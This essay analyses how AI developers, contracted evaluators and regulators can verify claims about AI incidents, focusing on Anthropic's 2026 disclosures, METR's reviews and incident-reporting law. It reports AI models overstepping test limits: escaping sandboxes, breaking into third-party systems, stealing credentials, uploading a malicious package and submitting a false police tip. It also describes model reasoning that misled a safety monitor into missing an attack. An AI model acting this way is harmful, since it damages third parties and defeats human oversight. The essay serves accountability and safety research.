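Some companies keep suspicious material longer. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep chats for up to two years if its safety classifiers flagged them, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. This can help a company catch repeat offenders, but the chats the classifiers missed tend to be deleted first. An auditor who arrived a year later could count the false alarms among the remaining chats, but would have trouble estimating the detection rate without knowing how many chats the classifiers missed.

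Zero-retention contracts restrict log storage the most. All three companies offered them to some business customers, agreeing not to store prompts and answers after processing them, with certain exceptions. Any claim that these customers did nothing wrong then rests mainly on the automatic checks that ran at the time. If the developer later builds a better monitor, it has no stored prompts and answers to test with it. The customer may have kept a copy, but may also be the one suspected of misuse.

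### How the first search missed an incident

The July report described the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". A reader would naturally have taken this to mean that Anthropic had reviewed every such run. The three incidents accounted for six of the 141,006 runs.

Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR. On 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an "agentic search", done by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

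In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to break into a practice machine when it accidentally gave another machine the target's network address, which made the target unreachable. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a way onto the internet and into a third party's computer, where it got administrator access using a password listed in a file. It collected more credentials there, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

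Anthropic had dated its earliest incidents to April, but the first was in January. Roughly seven months passed before anyone at the company knew of it. A better monitor would not have helped in July, because the search never passed these transcripts to it.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that runs its security tests, as well as many tests unrelated to security, training exercises, and the logs of subagents (helper models that another model starts). A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

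This is far better evidence than the July search. Finding all four known incidents is a modest test of the method, much like planting cases for a reviewer to find. If the incidents are treated as independent trials, the 95% lower limit on the detection rate is about 47%. Even that is generous, because Anthropic knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and all four happened in environments built by the same contractor. The search may do worse on other kinds of incident.

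Developers don't have the right to search every relevant run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The institute made this public on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

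### How the explanation changed

Anthropic also changed its account of why the incidents happened. In July, it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models believed real companies were part of the exercise, which Anthropic called arguably reasonable.

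By 31 August, Anthropic was also describing two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The full assessment on 9 September gave the evidence. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said it believed.

The two accounts differed widely in the Mythos 5 run. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and repeatedly described the internet around it as simulated. Anthropic later showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79% of them as likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

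Anthropic then re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs. Changing the model's stated belief about the target had little effect on its behaviour, even though that belief had seemed to explain it.

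Anthropic also revised the most reassuring part of the July report. The internal research model had stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism", while warning that a few incidents were not a controlled comparison. In September, Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the re-runs. The original transcript was accurate, but Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

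Both findings support leaving investigations to developers, since they came from experiments that someone with only the logs could not have run. But a third change needed no experiments. The July report says that Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September assessment adds that in one run the model deleted a user account and pulled users' chat histories. These actions were already in the transcript, so an outsider with the transcript in July could have reported them then.

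Haste explains some of this. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose promptly, and waiting until September would have left three victims uninformed for longer. But Anthropic could have notified the victims at once and been more tentative in public about the models' motives.

### A monitor persuaded by the model's reasoning

The September assessment also tested whether Anthropic's monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor works offline, reviewing transcripts after the fact with a Claude model instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. Anthropic found that this monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

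The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. The two figures are shares of actions within a single run, so they don't give a detection rate for incidents in general. They do show that a reviewer with the complete transcript can do worse than one with less of it.

Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. The monitor flagged the research model's run only because the model had written that it was doing harm. The commands and their results alone did not trigger a flag. For Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack. It seems sensible to run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning and examine the cases where the results differ.

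Other safeguards did better on the same incidents. Live monitors that Anthropic built afterwards to block sandbox escape attempts reliably caught the behaviour. The anti-hacking filters on its public models did too, but Anthropic does not use them in such tests because they react to almost any security exercise. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

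Anthropic itself published the unflattering 1% figure. It bears on everything else the company reports, because a clean result from that monitor would have meant little for a model that reasoned as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic could measure the gap only because it still had the transcript.

### Real websites and a false police tip

In its 9 October report, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considered these cases much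 less severe than the earlier break-ins, with "minimal real-world impact".

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of the incidents, which involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded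 it to investigators.

The harm was small, but 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. The dates don't show how much of that time Anthropic took to find the tip and how much it took to decide what to do. Either way, if the site had not treated the message as spam, detectives could have spent more than two months on a lead that a language model had made up.

The police had an independent record of the tip but no reason to look at it. Once they knew the date and the website, they could confirm what had happened to the message. Readers can't check what happened to the organisations that Anthropic leaves unnamed, so they have to take its word that the impact was minimal. Anthropic has good reasons for leaving out the names, but the omission also protects it from contradiction.

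The tip also shows why the wording of a claim matters. It was already in the police records when Anthropic reported in September that its search had found nothing else "of similar or worse severity". That statement could be true however many less severe incidents there were. Anthropic had set the severity threshold, and readers learned a month later what some of the cases below it looked like.

### Self-correction

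A defender of this view can say that the system worked. Anthropic found its own omission, published it within weeks and replaced its explanation with one less favourable to itself. On 10 September, a day after the assessment appeared, it also corrected two small errors. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. A company trying to hide things would not behave like this. Scientists and accountants also revise their findings, and few people take a correction as proof of dishonesty.

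This defence is persuasive about Anthropic's willingness to publish, but less so about its ability to find its own mistakes unaided. The July review followed OpenAI's disclosure, the missing transcripts were found during preparations for METR, and the assessment of 23 October concerned an incident that the UK institute had reported first. The best evidence that Anthropic can find its own mistakes is the report of 9 October, since the company presents it as part of an effort to publish such findings more often. It is impossible to say whether anyone would have found the January incident if no outside review had been expected.

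Readers also can't tell from a correction how many errors remain. If both searches had missed a fifth incident, the published record would be the same, as in Zhao's two histories. Anthropic chose which transcripts to search, and readers have no independent count of its runs to compare with the 481 million.

The argument from self-correction also applies only to companies that correct themselves. Google had the same right to decide what to publish, and it confirmed the Gemini break-ins only after a newspaper reported them. A company that isn't watching may also find nothing to correct. In its October 2026 review, for example, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

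## View two: contracted evaluators read the logs

A contracted evaluator can look for mistakes that a developer misses in its own logs, without the developer having to publish the logs. The developer picks the evaluator, agrees on what the evaluator may read, and usually keeps some control over what the evaluator publishes. METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence on such terms several times since 2025, so those reviews give a fair idea of how well the arrangement works.

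### The case for a few trusted readers

Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators see this material and publish their evidence and reasoning. A few people can read a transcript containing a victim's password without exposing the victim to anyone else, if they keep the transcript secure. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know whose unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

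An evaluator may also read the same evidence more sceptically than the company does. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The error was small, but how missing responses are counted matters when a company claims that something is absent.

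METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Readers therefore learned that Anthropic was probably right but that its argument was inadequate. A company reviewing itself has little reason to publish that criticism.

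Evaluators can test the monitors as well as read the logs. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A way around a monitor lowers its detection rate, so a clean result from it is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Someone who saw only the monitor's alerts could not have found these vulnerabilities. METR did similar work at OpenAI in October.

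### What each grade of access can rule out

Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, describe access to a model. They matter most for claims of no dangerous capability, where a failed test is hard to interpret. Roughly, each level lets evaluators rule out some innocent-looking explanations for the failure.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a failed test can help rule out | What remains possible |
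|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, with minimal background information | That the product readily gives dangerous help when asked in the ways tested | A refusal, a filter or a poor prompt hid the ability |
| AL2 | Some internal quantities and substantial information | That a specific dangerous answer was likely but happened not to come up | The ability needs better tools or further training to appear |
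| AL3 | The whole system and comprehensive information | That safeguards or simple unwillingness explain the failure | The evaluator trained the model badly or tested the wrong thing |

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester with AL1 access who tries 520 times has only a 5% chance of seeing it. AL2 access can include the model's probabilities for each next word, which the tester can multiply along that answer to calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to occur. With AL3 access, the tester can also train the model briefly on the task. If the model then does well, it probably had most of the ability already, and if it still fails, inability becomes a much better explanation.

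None of this shows what a model did in a test last July. An evaluator could have AL3 access to the model without ever seeing a log of its use.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, another proposal from January 2026, grades the audit as a whole. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). An auditor at AAL-1 can rule out some errors in the evidence supplied, but has to assume the developer supplied it honestly. AAL-2 and AAL-3 reduce how much the auditor takes on trust, but only AAL-4 aims to rule out serious deception.

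Zhao's same-records lemma still applies to an auditor who reads only the company's own logs, whatever the contract calls the access. To support a claim of no incident, the auditor also needs an independent record, such as a traffic log from a cloud host or a victim.

### The terms at Anthropic

By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary of the pledge doesn't specify what they may read or publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a more specific promise from a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", and their role would include checking that the company kept its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how it trains its models.

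Six METR employees now have this kind of access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave them company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, but it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

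Working inside the company should help evaluators most with checking that a search was complete. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts because of how the company searched for them. Unlike an evaluator who only receives a folder of files, one with a staff login can ask where else the company stores transcripts, count them, and compare the count with the number searched.

The redaction terms have changed too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, leaving its conclusions the same. Even an unused veto means that readers can infer little from the lack of a damning review, because they see only the reviews that the company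 allowed.

METR published its current principles on 14 October. In its November work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. Under the same rule, if the firm in Zhao's email example had redacted the mail gateway's count, its auditor could still have told readers that the verdict depended on information they couldn't see.

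For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted version, and it covers the redactions made for the public one. Comparing the two versions is a modest but useful check, because the evaluator can see whether the missing passages would have changed a reader's mind.

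### A factor of two

The hardest test of these terms so far concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Outsiders had no good way to check that the speedup was still below that threshold.

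METR had the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

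The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. But few people reading "not yet" would have guessed that the estimate was so close to the threshold, or that Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but also judges it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

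METR published a longer study on the same day, 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Most of the staff working on the study judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

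The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

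Anthropic's August sentence and METR's estimate make different comparisons, so this study doesn't directly refute the sentence. Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with AI to what it would be without AI. METR's estimate compares the present rate of progress with an earlier one, whatever the cause, and includes models newer than those of 15 July. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, removing that 80% would leave it at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.7. That factor would be higher if it counted any help AI was already giving before October 2025. The 1.97 figure and the hedged wording in the private report are still the most direct evidence on the August claim.

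Readers can examine the index figures, but not much of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was redacted, and that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

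METR's study also makes a claim of absence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An outsider therefore can't tell whether METR looked hard for bottlenecks and found none, or whether the evidence was thin. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, though he would have liked fewer of them and suggests that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

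The two November documents are decent evidence for contracted access. METR published the awkward comparison between the public and private wording, and Anthropic allowed it, though it could have redacted the private wording as non-public information. Anthropic seems to have redacted more to protect commercial secrets than to avoid embarrassment. But readers can't see what was removed, so they have to rely on METR and Anthropic for that judgment too.

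### Access that the developer can withdraw

A month before Anthropic announced that METR had employee-like access, Gyges argued that METR was no real check on the company because it wasn't independent, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on the last point, because a bank can't send its supervisors away if it dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

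METR's account of its earlier work gives this objection some support. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside companies might operate beyond their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the wish to keep good relations influenced the process. A company could drop out without METR announcing it, and METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions. An evaluator normally has some leverage because a developer that throws it out will look bad, but METR gave up that leverage by letting companies leave silently. It may have had little choice if it wanted four competitors to join a voluntary pilot.

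The new disclosure rule restores some leverage over redactions, but it doesn't stop a developer from ending the access. Gyges has a point about staffing. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, and Anthropic's widened search alone covered 481 million transcripts. METR reports commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so it can hire. METR also used free credit for Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, which lets a small team cover more material. But a team that relies on a model to read logs will also miss what the model misses, as Anthropic did with its agentic search in July.

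An evaluator's independence depends on both its funding and its social ties. METR is funded by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does accept "significant free tokens". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks lesser conflicts would usually disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, which is more than many evaluators offer but less strict than the rule for accountants.

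Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics object to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Presumably these critics fear that evaluators will exaggerate the risks, while Gyges worries that they will be too lenient. Publishing more of the evidence would help address both concerns, since readers could see whether the evaluator's conclusions follow from it.

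### Trusting the evaluator's judgment

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the developer. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but Cotra thinks they should not also have to trust that evaluators have made the right calls on hard scientific questions.

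In its reviews at Anthropic in 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with the company that the risk in question was low or very low. One would expect this agreement if Anthropic were right each time, but also if the evaluator were reluctant to offend its host. Readers can distinguish the two explanations by details such as METR's complaint about the survey or its calculation of 1.97, which a bare verdict of "low risk" would have left out.

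Cotra admits that full transparency isn't achievable. For example, METR published an appendix on its methods for an investigation at OpenAI, but not the prompts it had given to its AI tools. The November study, which appeared six weeks after Cotra's essay, only partly meets the standard. Readers can dispute the index figures and their wide range, but for the redacted material they have to accept the kind of expert judgment Cotra wanted them to be able to check. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's reading of the study, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That is a stronger claim than METR's "plausible" about the July models, and readers with only the public version can't easily decide between them.

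Cotra also doubts that "verifying" is the right job for evaluators at present, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra would have evaluators investigate open questions and produce new evidence instead. Zhao would make the company restate its claim until someone could test it. Zhao's approach seems better for a narrow question, such as whether a model broke out of a test environment in July. But there may be no settled way to measure the pace of research, as the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 suggests, which would make it hard to write a testable claim about it.

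### When the evaluator reports finding nothing

Evaluators run models too, so they also have logs that nobody else can read. On 31 August 2026, after other testers found that models had attacked real systems during their tests, METR wrote that it had done "an initial scan" of its evaluations. It had no evidence that any agents had hacked third parties during those evaluations, and it promised a more detailed update soon.

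The statement is suitably cautious, but it omits details METR would want from a developer: how many runs the scan covered, how many of them had internet access, and what share of real incidents the scan would have caught. Anthropic's first search, also hurried, had missed the January incident. METR's list of updates on 23 November had no entry for the promised follow-up, although that list isn't complete.

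The same post describes two security incidents at METR. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR and its security consultants believe the attackers got no sensitive information. Each evaluator with access to a developer's logs is another place the logs could leak from, and here too the public has only the evaluator's word that they did not leak.

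Some outside testers work under no-logging terms, which means the developer doesn't store what they send to the model or what it replies. This protects the testers, because the developer can't study their questions, train the next model to pass them, or follow an investigation as it happens. It also means that the testers hold the only transcripts, if they kept any. If they report that a model did nothing wrong, neither the developer nor a second evaluator can recheck the result with a better monitor. A neutral third party could hold an encrypted copy that neither side can open alone, which would keep the protection and preserve the transcripts for later review.

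### The report on Anthropic's incidents

METR's most relevant work for claims of no incident would be its independent review of the Anthropic models that attacked real organisations. Anthropic was preparing for the review in August, and in September it made an eight-week agreement with METR covering the incidents. If the eight weeks began that month, they ended by 25 November.

METR does not appear to have published the report by 5 December. Its list of updates did not include the report on 23 November, but the list also omitted two works METR had already published, the November study of Anthropic's research and the investigation at OpenAI. METR's front page on 5 December featured those two and nothing on Anthropic's incidents, but this is fairly weak evidence because a front page shows selected work. METR may still be writing the report, or it may still be discussing redactions with Anthropic.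 For now, readers who want to know what happened in the unpublished transcripts have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation, which it has already revised once.

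## View three: public authorities can demand the logs

METR can read Anthropic's records because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decides how much of METR's evidence the public sees. A public authority with legal powers would not need Anthropic's invitation to read the records or its permission to publish evidence from them. Supporters of this view want regulators to be able to order developers to keep logs, report incidents and hand over records, with penalties for refusing or lying.

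### Access that depends on consent

The main argument for this view is that a company that knows of a serious problem has much more reason to refuse a voluntary review than one that expects the review to go well. Suppose ten developers are asked for a voluntary review, and only the one with a serious undisclosed incident declines. The public then reads nine favourable reviews that are each accurate but together give a misleading picture of the industry.

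A company loses little by declining to cooperate voluntarily. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Five weeks earlier, the institute had published its finding that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a test. The timing doesn't show that the finding led to Anthropic's decision, but whatever the reason, the institute had no power to insist. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

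Voluntary access can also put a company's staff in a difficult position. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, in their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and the Associated Press reported that they dispute this. Whoever is right, a legal order would have made clear to both sides what the employees had to hand over.

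Voluntary reviews have still produced a good deal of evidence, including the institute's list of 19 actions against real people and organisations. The case for letting authorities demand logs depends on reviews that never took place, and nobody knows how many were missed or what they would have found.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing or built into regulated products, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The most capable general-purpose models are classed as posing "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the largest models.

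| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Can the authority get raw logs? | How long records must last | Penalty for a false or missing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Yes, on a reasoned request, if the provider controls them | Logs: at least 6 months | Missing report: set nationally. Misleading answer to an authority: up to €7.5m or 1% of worldwide turnover |
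| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, defined as above | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Probably, through its power to request information | No period for logs | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | Through the Act | Incident documentation: 5 years | Through the Act |
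| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Not through SB 53; the attorney general can subpoena them | Unredacted versions of published documents: 5 years. Logs: no period | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No specific power; the attorney general can subpoena them | Broadly as in California | Up to $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
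| US federal framework | Any incident involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials | By consent, or through general investigative powers | None | None specific; lying to federal investigators is a crime |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems give authorities the clearest right to raw logs. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 21 lets an authority demand them. But Regulation 2026/1744 has postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Zhao points out that even then, Article 12 won't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

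Those rules would not have covered the tests in which models attacked real companies in 2026, because a general-purpose model in a developer's test environment isn't normally a high-risk system. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also have been too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that kept transcripts only that long could have deleted the relevant ones before anyone looked.

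For general-purpose models, the Commission's powers are broad but less specific. Article 91 lets it request any information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is not enough or it is investigating a systemic risk. The office can obtain access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access or supplies incomplete information. Neither article mentions transcripts of past runs, so the Commission would have to argue that it needs them, and a provider could dispute this in court.

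The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. A developer could try to use this exemption for an incident involving a research prototype, like the one in Anthropic's July disclosure. The Code is harder to avoid here because it covers risk management during development, but signing it is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, although the Act's own duty to report serious incidents still applies to companies that don't sign.

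SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption probably protects a developer that reports "no incidents" after a careful search that missed one. A developer that never searched would have more trouble arguing that its statement was reasonable.

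American federal policy has developed quickly since October but is still mostly voluntary. In May and August, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned a senior Pentagon official to design the process. Three federal agencies then published incident-response practices, which are also voluntary. Developers' safety commitments to the White House are nonbinding too, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that participants would have to make them "more specific".

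The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, could change this. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme and provide code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Access to the code, data and weights would be most useful for checking claims about dangerous capabilities. To check a claim that no incident occurred, the government would also need the logs of past runs.

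### A missed incident creates no duty

The deadlines in the table start when a developer discovers an incident, becomes aware of it, or determines that it occurred, so they never start if the developer never finds the incident. Anthropic, for example, would have had no duty to report its January break-in until August, even if the break-in had met every threshold in the table.

Reporting rules can make the company with the worse monitor look safer. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable incidents in a year. One company's monitors find eight and the other's find three, and both companies report everything they find. Neither has broken the rules, but the company with the better monitor gets more paperwork and bad publicity.

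Even a known incident may fall below the legal threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold in SB 53. The law's definition explains why. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without causing such harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

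Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill covered incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might have covered the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack raised that risk.

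By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 third parties of misaligned activity by its models. According to Duball, some of the models had bypassed security controls or may have impaired online services. The notices went to the affected organisations, and an authority relying only on SB 53 reports could have missed most of the cases. The EU's wider rules did better. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation after such a report, or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

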